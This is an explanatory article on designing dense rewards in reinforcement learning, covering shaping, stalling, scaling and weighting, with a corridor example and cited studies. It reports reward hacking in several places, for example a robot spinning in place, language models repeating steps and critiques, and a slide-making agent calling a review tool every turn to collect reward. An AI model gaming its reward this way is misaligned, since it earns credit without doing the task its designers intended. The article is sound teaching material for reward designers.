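# Designing dense rewards in reinforcement learning: the standard practices, and why no systematic method exists

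## What is a dense reward, and why do designers add one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have trained game players, robot controllers and language models this way. If designers reward the agent only for finishing the task, it often has nothing to learn from, because an untrained agent hardly ever finishes. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, making the reward dense. Engineers have rules of thumb for choosing these rewards, and theorists have proved a few guarantees about them, but no known procedure takes a description of a task and returns rewards that work.

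### The basic terms

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, and an action is a choice available to the agent in that state. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state until the agent succeeds, fails or reaches a time limit.

The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually discounted. The discounted return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, and it encourages the agent to reach its goals sooner. Murphy adds that an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 behaves as if every step had a 1% chance of being the last, so its horizon is roughly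 100 steps. The value function is the return the agent can expect from a given state (or state and action) if it follows a given policy.

The designer judges the trained agent by a separate measure, the task metric, such as how often a robot hand turns a cube the right way up or how many moves it needs. The reward is a training signal, and the designer may change it freely if the change produces an agent that scores better on the task metric. Many of the difficulties with dense rewards come from differences between the reward and the task metric.

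### A robot in a corridor

As an example, a robot is in a corridor with cells numbered from 0 to 10. It starts in cell 0, moves one cell left or right at each step, and stays put if it bumps into the wall at cell 0. Entering cell 10 earns a reward of +1 and ends the episode. All other steps earn 0, and the discount factor is 0.99.

A cell's value depends on the robot's policy. A robot that starts in cell 0 and always steps right reaches the goal on the tenth step, for a return of 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. If it tosses a coin to choose each step instead, the value of cell 0 drops to about 0.43.

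The +1 is a sparse reward, one that is zero except at rare events, usually success or failure. An untrained robot hasn't learned which way to go, so suppose it moves left or right with equal probability at each step. From cell 0 it needs two steps on average to reach cell 1. From cell 1 it needs four to reach cell 2 for the first time, since half the time it first moves back to cell 0. Each further cell adds two more, up to twenty for the last. The total is 2 + 4 + … + 20 = 110 steps, and only the last earns a reward. With the goal at cell 20 the total is 420, so doubling the distance makes the search take almost four times as long.

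A wrong step in the corridor only wastes time. If one step left ended the episode, as one slip may for a walking robot, the coin-tossing robot would need ten correct choices in a row, which happens once in 1,024 episodes on average. With twenty cells, it would succeed in about one episode in a million.

Learning is still slow after the robot first reaches the goal. The simplest value-learning methods update each state's estimate using the estimate for the next state. If all estimates start at zero, the first success changes only the estimate for cell 9. Even if the robot walked straight to the goal in every later episode, each episode would give only one more cell a nonzero estimate, and cell 0's would not change until the tenth success. With a reward only at the goal, the agent also relies on discounting to distinguish good moves from bad ones. Murphy shows this on a similar grid of five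 states with a reward of 1 at one end. With a discount factor of 0, only the final move into the goal has any value. With a factor of 1, both directions look equally good everywhere, because the agent can always reach the goal eventually. A factor of 0.9 favours the shortest path.

A designer can add a second reward of +0.1 for each cell the robot moves toward cell 10 and −0.1 for each cell it moves away. In Murphy's notation, the new reward is r′ = r + F, where r is the task reward and F is the shaping term, the extra reward that guides learning. The new reward is dense, meaning that it gives graded feedback at every step or nearly every step. The robot can now start learning before it ever reaches cell 10. Once it has tried both directions in each of the ten cells, a total of twenty different moves, the immediate rewards alone are enough to identify the right policy.

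The shaping term also changes the return, which often causes confusion. Walking straight to the goal used to earn 0.91 and now earns about 1.87, although the robot takes the same ten steps. Returns under different reward functions are not comparable, so a designer has to use the task metric to find out whether the shaping term helped.

The term works here because its designer already knew that the goal lay to the right. Murphy describes shaping as a way to add prior knowledge about what good states look like, and warns that it can change which policy is best. A football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend. In another well-known case, a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles. There is a theorem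 that identifies one family of shaping terms that cannot change the best policy. General advice on how much to add tends to be vague. For example, Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, correctly say that a reward should be "sparse enough to prevent trivial solutions but dense enough to facilitate learning", but this gives a designer very little guidance.

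### From pigeons to robots

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. According to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner first shaped an animal's behaviour by hand in 1943, when he and two graduate students taught a pigeon to bowl by swatting a wooden ball with its beak. The term first appeared in print in Skinner's 1951 *Scientific American* article, which explained how to teach a dog to hold its head high. The trainer picks a line on the wall, rewards the dog whenever its head rises above it, then picks a higher line. Peterson suspects that Skinner had never tried this. When a writer from *LOOK* magazine brought a Dalmatian and asked to see it run up a wall, Skinner trained it to do so in twenty minutes.

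Skinner raised the requirement as the dog improved. Once the dog could reach the second mark, he stopped giving it meat for reaching the first. Reinforcement learning has mostly dropped this practice. The usual dense reward is a formula that stays fixed throughout training, so it keeps rewarding the early stages long after the agent has mastered them, and the agent can keep collecting that reward without finishing the task.

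Roboticists took up the idea in the 1990s. Dorigo and Colombetti (1994), in *Robot shaping*, used reinforcement learning to train robots towards a behaviour that the trainer had specified in advance, and reported that results from simulation carried over smoothly to real machines. Mataric (1996), in *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, came closer to the modern dense reward with "progress estimators", functions that give positive or negative reward according to measurable progress towards a particular goal. Four wheeled robots had to learn to forage for pucks by matching situations to behaviours such as searching or heading home. Each situation was defined by whether the robot was holding a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was close, and whether it was night. These four conditions gave only sixteen situations, but the task was still hard for real robots, which had noisy sensors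 and kept getting in each other's way.

Over twenty trials, Mataric compared a reward only for dropping a puck at home, separate rewards for several goals, and those separate rewards with progress estimators added. The estimators were meant to do more than speed up learning. A robot rewarded only on delivery may succeed by luck after a string of poor choices, and learn those choices along with the good ones. Feedback on progress makes this less likely, and it also discourages the robot from thrashing between behaviours. Shaped rewards do not always help, though Mataric believed they would speed up learning in any domain. In another set of foraging experiments, *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, they did statistically no better than a plain reward for each robot's own performance, though both did better than a reward shared by the whole team.

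### Two comparisons from 2026

Designers still run this kind of comparison, usually as a side experiment in a paper about something else. Two from 2026 are worth examining, partly because they show how loosely people use the word "sparse".

*Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Oppliger, Stifter et al., 2026) describes an agent trained to align crystals. Before scattering X-rays or neutrons off a crystal, physicists often have to turn it until one of its symmetry axes lines up with the beam. This is slow manual work that relies on reading patterns of diffraction spots. The agent receives the pattern as an 84-by-84-pixel image and outputs two rotation angles of at most ten degrees each. It succeeds if it brings the crystal within five degrees of a target axis in at most 50 steps.

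The dense reward at step t is 100 × (previous distance − new distance) / (starting distance × √t), where distance means the angle to the nearest target. Reaching the target earns a further 100. If the crystal starts 60 degrees from the target and the first turn brings it 10 degrees closer, the agent earns about 16.7. The same 10 degrees at the fourth step would earn half as much because of the square root, so early progress earns more. The sparse version keeps the 100 for reaching the target but replaces the distance-based reward with −1 per step. This penalty is not zero, but it is the same for a good turn and a bad one, so it carries no information about direction.

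Oppliger and colleagues tested the dense and sparse rewards on a cubic crystal, each with five training runs that differed only in their random seed. The agent learned faster with the dense reward, but the sparse version had caught up by the end of training. They show the learning curves but don't quantify the speed-up.

In the other comparison, from *TouchWGNN*, Ning, Zhao and Liu (2026) trained a simulated five-fingered hand with 20 controllable joints to turn a cube to a target orientation and to swap two Baoding balls (metal balls that people roll around in the palm for exercise). They used three random seeds. The dense reward for the cube task, the simpler of the two, is a weighted sum of seven terms, including the distance between cube and hand, the remaining orientation error, a penalty for large movements, a penalty for dropping the cube, and a success bonus with a weight of 500.

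This experiment compares a dense reward with a slightly less dense one. The "sparse" version of the cube reward removes only the term that rewards rotating the cube away from its initial orientation and the penalty for dropping it, which is rare. It keeps the distance and orientation terms, which both give feedback at every step. For the balls, the sparse version removes three terms that concern position and contact but keeps the one that rewards spinning the balls around each other.

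With that caveat, the result resembles the one for crystals. On the cube, both versions reached similarly high success rates, but the fuller reward got there sooner. On the balls, success again rose faster with the fuller reward. Ning and colleagues also point out that the fuller cube reward produced higher returns throughout training. The success rates are better evidence, because the two versions add up different terms and comparing their returns therefore means little, as with the corridor's 0.91 and 1.87.

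Both papers support a modest claim: extra feedback can save training time on a task that the agent would have learned anyway. They don't provide much evidence about tasks where a sparse reward fails outright, because the sparse reward worked in both studies. A cubic crystal has several equivalent target axes, and an agent that can turn it by up to ten degrees about each of two axes has a fair chance of hitting one by accident. Neither study includes a task like the harder version of the corridor, where one wrong step ends the episode. Designers rely on dense rewards most for such tasks. A similar problem arises in training language models. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, notes that training from human feedback typically scores a response only once it is complete, which makes it hard to tell which word choices deserve the credit.

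### Three rules of thumb

A designer who adds intermediate rewards must choose their size, timing and form. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Rewards* lists scale, magnitude, frequency and potential for exploitation among the important considerations. Much of the usual advice comes down to three practices.

"Continuous harvesting" means letting the agent collect some reward at every step as it progresses, not only at milestones, though this practice has no settled name. Normalisation means rescaling rewards or returns so that their size suits the learning algorithm and no single term dominates the others. A smooth reward changes gradually as the state changes, without jumps or long flat stretches.

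The crystal formula follows all three up to a point. It rewards every degree of progress, and it divides by the starting distance so that a crystal 80 degrees off and one 20 degrees off offer about the same total. The reward also varies continuously with the angle, until the agent crosses the five-degree line and receives 100 points at once. Even with this formula, Oppliger and colleagues had to find the ten-degree limit on each turn by experiment. The limit balanced stable training against quick alignment for that particular reward, and larger turns made training unstable. Such experimentation is ordinary practice, and in surveys most practitioners say they arrive at their rewards by trial and error.

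## How can an agent be paid at every step without being paid to stall?

Continuous harvesting, or rewarding the agent as it goes, comes in several forms. They behave similarly while the agent makes progress but give different rewards once it stops. The table below lists the main forms for the corridor, where d is the robot's distance from cell 10 before a step and d′ is its distance afterwards. The robot may now stand still as well as move.

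| Form | Reward for one step | Reward per step for waiting in cell 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 1 − d′/10 | +0.9 |
| Negative distance | −d | −1 |
| Change in distance | 0.1 × (d − d′) | 0 |
| New records only | 0.1 × max(0, m − d′), where m is the smallest distance so far | 0 |
| Subgoal bonus | +0.5 on first entering cell 5 | 0 |
| Cost per step | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Staying-alive bonus | +0.1 until the episode ends | +0.1 |

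Each of these is added to a finishing bonus, which in the original task is the +1 for entering cell 10. Most rewards used in practice combine several of these forms.

### When waiting pays

Under the closeness reward, a robot standing in cell 9 earns 0.9 on every step. Over an endless episode, this adds up to 0.9 + 0.9γ + 0.9γ² + … = 0.9/(1 − γ), or 90 with a discount factor of 0.99. Stepping into cell 10 ends the episode and earns only the finishing bonus of 1. Even if the bonus is raised to 10, waiting earns nine times as much as finishing. Forbidding the robot to stand still hardly helps, since moving back and forth between cells 8 and 9 earns about 85.

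To keep the robot from stalling, the bonus for finishing has to exceed c/(1 − γ), where c is the reward for one step of waiting. That threshold is 90 here. If the bonus is B and the robot waits k steps in cell 9 before finishing, it collects 90(1 − γᵏ) from waiting and γᵏB from finishing, for a total of 90 + γᵏ(B − 90). Each extra step of waiting raises this total if B is below 90 but lowers it if B is above 90, in which case the robot does best to finish at once.

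The bound is 9 for a discount factor of 0.9, 90 for 0.99 and 900 for 0.999. Raising the discount factor to make an agent more far-sighted can therefore cause stalling under a reward that used to work. Without discounting, no bonus is large enough, because the robot loses nothing by postponing it.

A time limit lowers the bonus needed to make finishing at once better than never finishing, but it doesn't lower the bonus needed to prevent stalling. With a limit of 100 steps, the robot reaches cell 9 with 91 steps left, and waiting them all out is worth about 54. A bonus of 60 therefore makes finishing at once better than never finishing. But a robot that can observe the clock can do better still by waiting in cell 9 and entering the goal on the very last step, for a total of about 78. Only a bonus above 90 rules this out. Many training programs also treat a time limit as an interruption rather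 than an ending, and add the estimated value of the state the robot was in when time ran out. The robot then learns as if it could wait forever, so even making finishing better than never finishing again takes a bonus above 90.

Changing the termination rule can be simpler. If the episode continues after the robot arrives, and cell 10 keeps giving a closeness reward of 1 per step, then standing at the goal is worth 100 and standing in cell 9 is worth only 90. The robot therefore walks to the goal without a bonus.

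A staying-alive bonus raises the same problem, because in a task with an end it rewards the agent for not finishing. At 0.1 per step, the bonus is worth 10 over an endless episode, ten times the corridor's own reward. Such a bonus makes sense for a walking robot whose whole task is to stay upright, because a longer episode means the robot has done better.

### When quitting pays

A negative-distance reward never rewards waiting, but its penalties add up on the way to the goal. If the penalty for each step is the distance to the goal from the cell the robot is leaving, walking straight there adds up to 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55. Suppose a hatch in cell 0 ends the episode with a penalty of 20, as a fall or a collision might for a real robot. Dropping through the hatch loses 20, while finishing the task loses 54 even after the +1 for reaching the goal, so the best policy is to drop through the hatch.

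The same reasoning as before gives the bonus needed to prevent this. Let A be the return from the best alternative to finishing, P the discounted sum of the step rewards on the way to the goal, and n the number of steps. Finishing is better if

B > (A − P) / γⁿ⁻¹.

Without discounting, A is −20 and P is −55, so the bonus must exceed 35. With a discount factor of 0.99, it must exceed about 36.5. A per-step penalty works the same way on a smaller scale. At 0.1 per step, the penalties on the straight walk add up to 1, which cancels the reward for reaching the goal, so any way to end the episode without a penalty is as good as finishing.

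These figures assume a robot that has already learned the way to the goal. The coin-tossing robot wanders for 110 steps on average, mostly far from the goal, and its expected total penalty, calculated exactly from its visits to each cell, is 770. At that stage of training, taking a hatch with a penalty of 20 is much better than wandering, and a bonus of 36.5 won't change that. If the robot learns to take the hatch before it learns to walk to the goal, it may never discover that walking would have been better.

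On the same scale, a closeness reward of 1 − d/10 and a negative-distance reward of −d/10 differ only by a constant 1 per step, though they seem to fail for opposite reasons. Adding a constant b to every step changes the return of an n-step episode by b(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). If all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. If the agent can influence when the episode ends, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones. Shifting a reward just to keep it positive may therefore change the task.

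### Paying only for changes

The remaining forms avoid both problems by giving no reward when nothing changes. When the reward is the change in distance, each step away cancels a step forward, so the rewards over an episode add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, whatever route the robot takes. This cancellation requires a penalty for moving away. If the designer gives +0.1 for each step toward the goal but forgets the −0.1 for each step away, a robot in cell 8 can shuttle between cells 8 and 9 for a return of about 5.0, compared with about 1.2 for walking to the goal.

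With discounting, rewarding the plain difference in potential gives the agent a small net reward for stepping forward and then back, because the penalty comes one step after the reward and is discounted more. Potential-based shaping removes this gain by multiplying the new state's potential by γ, which provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

A designer can use the same construction for anything that has a running score. *Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models* (Lim, Novoseller and colleagues, 2022) trains an agent to choose a series of scientific experiments. After each experiment, it rewards the agent with the change in an information score. These rewards add up to the total information gained, which would have been the obvious reward to give at the end.

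*Fiatlux* (Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses several of these forms side by side and explains why. In its benchmark, a simulated humanoid robot has to place a ladder, climb it, replace a dead light bulb and drop the old one into a crate. For each subgoal, such as bringing the fresh bulb to the socket, *Fiatlux* defines progress as (starting distance − current distance) / starting distance, limited to between 0 and 1, and rewards the change in progress at each step. As in the crystal reward, dividing by the starting distance makes arrival worth the same from every starting layout. The formula doesn't work for removing the old bulb, which starts in its socket at a distance of almost zero, so for that subgoal *Fiatlux* measures how far the bulb has moved out, up to 10 centimetres.

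For a separate ladder-climbing task, Bushuyeu and colleagues reward only height gained above the robot's previous maximum, so a robot that slips and climbs again gets nothing for regaining lost height. They reject this rule for the bulbs because a robot could carry the old bulb almost to the crate, drop it, and keep nearly all the disposal reward. Rewarding the change in progress instead makes the final total reflect where the bulb ended up. On the ladder, a fall incurs a separate penalty and ends the episode.

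Rewarding records has another drawback. Whether a step is rewarded depends on how far the agent got earlier in the episode, so an agent that observes only its current position will see the same move rewarded at some times and not at others.

Subgoal bonuses are safe if the agent can collect each one only once. If the corridor robot earned +0.5 every time it entered cell 5, shuttling between cells 4 and 5 would be worth about 25. The hazard is greater in the light-bulb benchmark, because a bulb stays in its socket once inserted. An episode lasts up to 72,000 steps, and a perfect run earns at most 55 points, including 5 for inserting the fresh bulb. If the robot earned those 5 points on every step with the bulb in place, it could insert the bulb halfway through the episode, stand still, and collect 180,000 points. Bushuyeu and colleagues therefore give each completion bonus only on the first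 step at which its condition holds. They argue for this reward but report no results for a policy trained on it.

### Stalling when finishing pays more

The bounds above tell a designer whether stalling is the best policy. In practice an agent may also stall when it isn't.

*Sight Over Site* (Kuhlmann, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot to move through a building until it could see a given target. The robot received up to 0.2 per step for facing the target and 2.5 for each metre of progress toward a good viewpoint, with a penalty of 0.05 per step. It gained 10 for success and lost 10 for a collision or for running past 100 steps. During training, the robot often rotated in place until time ran out, collecting the reward for facing the target.

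Their published weights suggest why. A robot that faces the target for a whole episode earns at most 99 × 0.15, or about 15, then loses 10 for the timeout, which leaves about 5. Reaching the viewpoint, on average some two metres away, earns roughly 15, so a competent robot should go there. But robots crash often early in training, and one that crashes on more than about 40% of its attempts does better on average by staying where it is.

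Kuhlmann and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty of 0.5 per step when the robot stayed in almost the same place for more than three steps. By the same arithmetic, standing still for a whole episode now earns about −43. The final policy succeeded in 81% of test episodes under the strictest rules, which allowed no contact with walls. The penalty addresses only one behaviour, which they found by watching the robot rather than by deriving it from the reward.

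### Distances that mislead

All these calculations assume that a smaller distance means real progress. Suppose the corridor is bent into a U, so that only a wall separates cell 0 from cell 10. If the designer measures distance in a straight line, the first five steps along the correct route all take the robot further from the goal. Rewarding changes in distance doesn't fix this. The rewards still cancel over the whole walk, but the robot receives a run of negative rewards before any positive ones.

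In *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions*, Jianu (2025) trained a simulated catheter to move through bending blood vessels and enter one of two arteries branching off the aorta. The reward at each step was the negative straight-line distance to the target, plus 10 for coming within 8 millimetres of it. Episodes ended only at the target or after 2,000 steps, so the catheter couldn't avoid further penalties by failing early. Jianu warns of a different problem, a local minimum in which the catheter enters the wrong artery because this brings it closer to the target, and must then back out, losing reward, to correct the mistake. In one version of the aorta, the best agent reached the nearer artery in 83% of trials but the further one, which has more branches around it, in only 37%. This is consistent with the warning, but the comparison varies the anatomy rather than the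 reward, so it can't show that the reward caused the difference.

*A Prior Knowledge-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Method Enhancing Autonomous Guidewire Navigation* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared two distance-based rewards for an agent steering a guidewire (the thin wire that surgeons thread through a vessel ahead of a catheter) through simulated liver veins. When the reward used straight-line distance, the trained agent failed in all 50 trials, hesitating and oscillating where the vessels forked. When the reward used distance measured along the vessels, the agent succeeded in 98% of trials. Coarser state readings, combined with a short memory of recent ones, raised the success rate to 100% and cut the average number of steps from 64 to 58. The result comes from a single vein model, but a jump from 0% to 98% is unlikely to be due to chance.

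The guidewire reward combines three of the forms in the table with a finishing bonus. Two of its terms could be exploited by an agent free to choose its step size. One adds a fixed amount if the wire got closer and subtracts the same amount if it did not, whatever the size of the move, so the agent could gain reward by taking several short steps forward and one long step back. The other gives a reward for each new record, equal to the total progress so far rather than the latest improvement, so halving the step length would double the number of records and roughly double the reward. The guidewire can advance or retreat only two millimetres at a time, which leaves little room for either exploit, but a robot with variable steps would not have that limit.

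Other work on guidewires also measures distance along the vessels. *Sim4EndoR* (2025) rewards a reduction in path length, accounting for the vessel's curvature. *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Two Device Navigation of Cerebral Vessels* (2025) rewards changes in path length and subtracts a penalty when the force at the wire's tip exceeds 0.85 newtons. The researchers set the weights by training, checking success rate, procedure time and tip force, then adjusting and training again.

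### Paying language models for single steps

When a language model solves a mathematics problem in a series of written reasoning steps, the designer can reward only the final answer (an outcome reward) or score the individual steps (a process reward). The step scores usually come from a process reward model, a second network trained to judge whether a step is correct.

The sign of the step reward matters here, as it does in the corridor. If each step earns the estimated probability that it is correct, a longer solution earns more. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the logarithm of that probability, which is never positive. A step judged 95% likely to be correct then earns about −0.05, and twenty such steps earn about −1, so the model has a reason to write as few steps as possible. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*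 (2025), trained models often add many correct but unnecessary steps, or use extremely few, without getting more answers right. The survey doesn't sort these cases by the sign of the reward, so the link to the corridor is an inference.

Agents usually stall by repeating steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that process rewards led models to repeat needless steps, and proposes two remedies. One caps the step reward so that most steps receive zero and only poor ones are penalized. The other rewards the difference between the scores of adjacent steps, so that the intermediate scores cancel in the total, as distances do in the corridor.

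This problem still occurs. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques, with a process reward for resembling human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, so its responses grew very long and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The paper responded by instructing the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for a single calculus problem that is designed to prevent the same behavior. A correct answer earns 1, a known near miss earns 0.6, and any other answer earns its process score. A response that goes in circles without reaching the answer loses 0.3.

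Agents that act over many turns can stall more literally. In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to make slide decks by calling tools for tasks such as web search, slide creation and deck review. The model had up to 35 turns, and the reward for each turn was the change in the deck's quality score, which runs from 0 to 1. A successful call added 0.01, a failed call subtracted 0.02, and successfully finalising the deck added 0.1.

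After 200 training steps, the model completed 46 of 48 test assignments, with an average quality of 0.724. After 1,000 steps, it called the review tool on all 35 turns and made no slides. The review tool succeeds whatever the state of the deck, so the model earned a reward of 0.01 for each call, or 0.35 in total.

As with the inspection robot, another policy would have earned more reward. A deck of average quality would have earned about 1, but creating slides can fail and reviewing them cannot. The training method also exaggerated tiny differences. It compared two attempts at a time and scored the better one +1 and the worse one −1, so a reward difference of 0.01 counted as much as a difference of 1. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam name this as one of three causes, along with the flat bonus and the lack of any penalty for drifting away from the original model, but they didn't test the three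 separately. They also describe their step reward as potential-based shaping, which is supposed to leave the best policy unchanged. That argument can apply to the change in quality, but not to the 0.01 for each successful call. For future systems, they suggest that using tools which only report information should be penalized, or should earn less reward each time.

### Outcome rewards and the present debate

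One way to avoid these problems is to stop rewarding steps. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way on reasoning tasks (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The model earned one reward for a correct final answer, checked by fixed rules or test cases, and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

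DeepSeek explained its choice by saying that models trained at large scale had learned to exploit neural reward models, and that retraining those reward models took a lot of computing power and complicated the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of the project, adds two reasons from the original report: it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.

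DeepSeek objected mainly to scores that a model can learn to fool, and it avoided learned reward models for final answers too. Its objection would not apply to a process reward that a program could check exactly, although people often cite its decision as evidence against dense rewards in general.

The starting model also made the choice easier. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time will get at least one of 16 independent attempts right about 93% of the time, so the model could earn the sparse reward fairly often. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says more generally that results depend heavily on whether the starting model already produces some high-reward answers. A model learns nothing from a correct-answer reward on problems it never solves, just as the corridor robot learns nothing if it never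 reaches cell 10. The paper also says that outcome rewards cannot catch faulty reasoning that leads to a correct answer.

By 2026 the debate had largely shifted from whether to reward steps to how to combine step rewards with rewards for the final answer. *VeriGate* (2026) assumes that step scores are useful and aims to add them without losing the reliability of a checked answer. It gates the step scores with a verifier, a program that checks the answer. The 2025 survey lists a similar method for writing code, Posterior-GRPO, in which the reward for reasoning depends on what happens when the code runs. This kind of gating limits stalling because a model can no longer earn its reward from steps alone while failing the task.

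A weighted sum gives no such protection. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) defines its mixed reward as λ times the proportion of correct steps plus (1 − λ) times the outcome reward, and tries λ at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. When λ is 0.9, a solution with every step right but the wrong final answer receives 0.9, while a correct answer with no recognised steps receives 0.1. When λ is 0.1, these rewards are swapped. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that mixed rewards are complicated to calibrate and may send conflicting signals.

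## How should rewards be scaled and combined?

A weight such as λ sets how much one reward counts relative to another. The designer must also choose the overall scale of the rewards. In theory, this scale doesn't affect which policy is best, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number. The corridor robot should walk right whether cell 10 is worth 1 point or 1,000. In practice, however, a program that learns well from one of these rewards may learn nothing from the other.

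### Why size matters

Most deep reinforcement learning agents use a neural network to predict returns. Training compares each prediction with a target, then changes the network in proportion to the error times a learning rate that the designer fixes in advance. If the returns are a thousand times larger, so are the errors, and a learning rate that worked before makes the network overshoot. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives this as the reason one set of training settings rarely suits several tasks.

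The effect is stronger in the network's lower layers. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt et al., 2016) shows that updates to these layers depend on the error multiplied by the final layer's weights, both of which grow with the targets. Doubling the targets therefore quadruples these updates. Popular optimisers such as Adam divide each update by its recent size, which cancels a constant factor. They help less when the size changes suddenly, or when one network learns from several errors of very different sizes.

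Reward size also affects exploration. The widely used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm usually adds an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the agent's choices random. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, one of which earns Δ more, and the entropy bonus has weight α. The policy that maximises reward plus bonus picks the better action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/α)). If Δ and α are both 0.1, this probability is 73%. Multiplying the rewards by ten raises it to 99.995%, and dividing them by ten lowers it to 52%. Large rewards can therefore end exploration too early, while small ones can leave the agent acting almost at random. The first version of soft actor-critic, an algorithm built around this bonus, needed careful tuning of the reward scale for this reason. A later version adjusts α automatically to maintain a chosen level of randomness.

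### Subtracting an average can change the task

Dividing rewards by a positive number, such as their standard deviation, is safe in principle. Standard normalisation also subtracts the mean, which adds a constant to the reward at every step and so favours longer or shorter episodes if the agent can influence their length.

In the corridor, subtracting the average reward makes waiting better than reaching the goal. With a reward of −d per step, the coin-tossing robot's rewards total −770 over 110 steps, an average of −7. Subtracting this average turns the reward into 7 − d. A robot waiting in cell 9 then receives 6 per step, which adds up to 600 over an endless episode with a discount factor of 0.99, while stepping into the goal gives it 7 once. Under the original reward, the robot gained nothing by waiting. For this reason, programs that rescale the rewards of individual steps usually divide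 them without subtracting the average.

Adding a constant to the reward can also slow learning, even when it doesn't change the best policy. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) point out in *Return-based Scaling* that the network must then learn to predict how long each episode will last, which can take up most of its learning.

### Metres and joules

When a reward has several terms, their relative sizes define the task. Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup half a metre, and the designer rewards progress and penalises energy use. The table gives the total reward for four behaviours, ignoring discounting.

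| Behaviour | Progress | Energy | Metres − joules | Metres − kilojoules | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 0 m | 0 J | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop halfway | 0.25 m | 10 J | −9.75 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Finish slowly | 0.5 m | 40 J | −39.5 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Finish quickly | 0.5 m | 100 J | −99.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

If the designer subtracts energy in joules from distance in metres, the arm does best to stay still. If the energy is measured in kilojoules instead, the arm does best to finish slowly. The designer may not have noticed that choosing the unit also set how heavily energy counts against distance.

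The last column divides each quantity by the largest value the designer expects, then applies a weight, which gives progress/0.5 − 0.2 × energy/100. In general, the reward is the sum of wᵢxᵢ/mᵢ, where xᵢ is a quantity, mᵢ its expected maximum and wᵢ its weight. The normalised totals are exactly twice those in the kilojoule column, so both rewards define the same task, in which a metre of progress is worth 1,000 joules. Normalisation makes this exchange rate easier to read, because the weight of 0.2 shows that using the full energy budget subtracts a fifth of what finishing adds. The designer still has to choose the rate.

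The designer still has to choose the weight on the energy penalty. If it rises from 0.2 to 2, the arm earns 0.3 for stopping halfway and 0.2 for finishing slowly, so it does better by leaving the cup in mid-air. The expected maximum energy use matters just as much, because guessing 1,000 joules instead of 100 would cut the penalty to a tenth without changing the weight.

A real reward is harder to interpret. In *Multi-log grasping using reinforcement learning and virtual visual servoing*, Wallin, Wiberg and Servin (2024) trained a simulated forestry crane to pick up several logs at once. A successful lift earned up to 25 for gripping the logs near their common centre of mass, plus 1.12 per log. By their formula, missing the centre by 15 centimetres reduces the reward by about as much as leaving one log behind. A second term guided the crane through approaching, gripping and lifting, and a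 third penalised energy use.

For the trained agent, which lifted at least one log in 95% of attempts, the three terms contributed 92%, 10% and −2% of the accumulated reward. Wallin and colleagues intended the first term to dominate, but they note that these shares depend on what the agent learns, so they couldn't have been calculated from the formula alone. The shares also change during training. A crane that has never lifted a log gets nothing from the first term, and its only positive reward comes from the guiding term. A term with a small share at the end of training may therefore still have been important for learning.

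### Clipping and compression

In 2015, DeepMind's DQN agent learned to play dozens of Atari games with the same training settings. Because scores differ enormously between games, the program clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet worth 10 points and a ghost worth up to 1,600 both gave a reward of 1. The table compares clipping with other ways of shrinking these rewards.

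| Method | Pellet | Ghost | Ghost's worth in pellets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 10 | 1,600 | 160 |
| Divide by 400 | 0.025 | 4 | 160 |
| Square root: √(r + 1) − 1 | 2.3 | 39 | 17 |
| Logarithm: ln(r + 1) | 2.4 | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Clip to ±1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under clipping, an agent whose rewards are all at least 1 maximises how many it collects and ignores their size. Van Hasselt and colleagues call this a good heuristic for Atari but warn that it doesn't carry over to other domains and sometimes produces a different style of play. Clipping also doesn't scale up rewards that are too small.

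Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, used a similar rule in the game *Minecraft*, with reward functions written by a language model. One function covered success and disasters such as death, and the other covered progress. The program kept only their signs:

R = sgn(sparse) × 1 + sgn(dense) × 0.1

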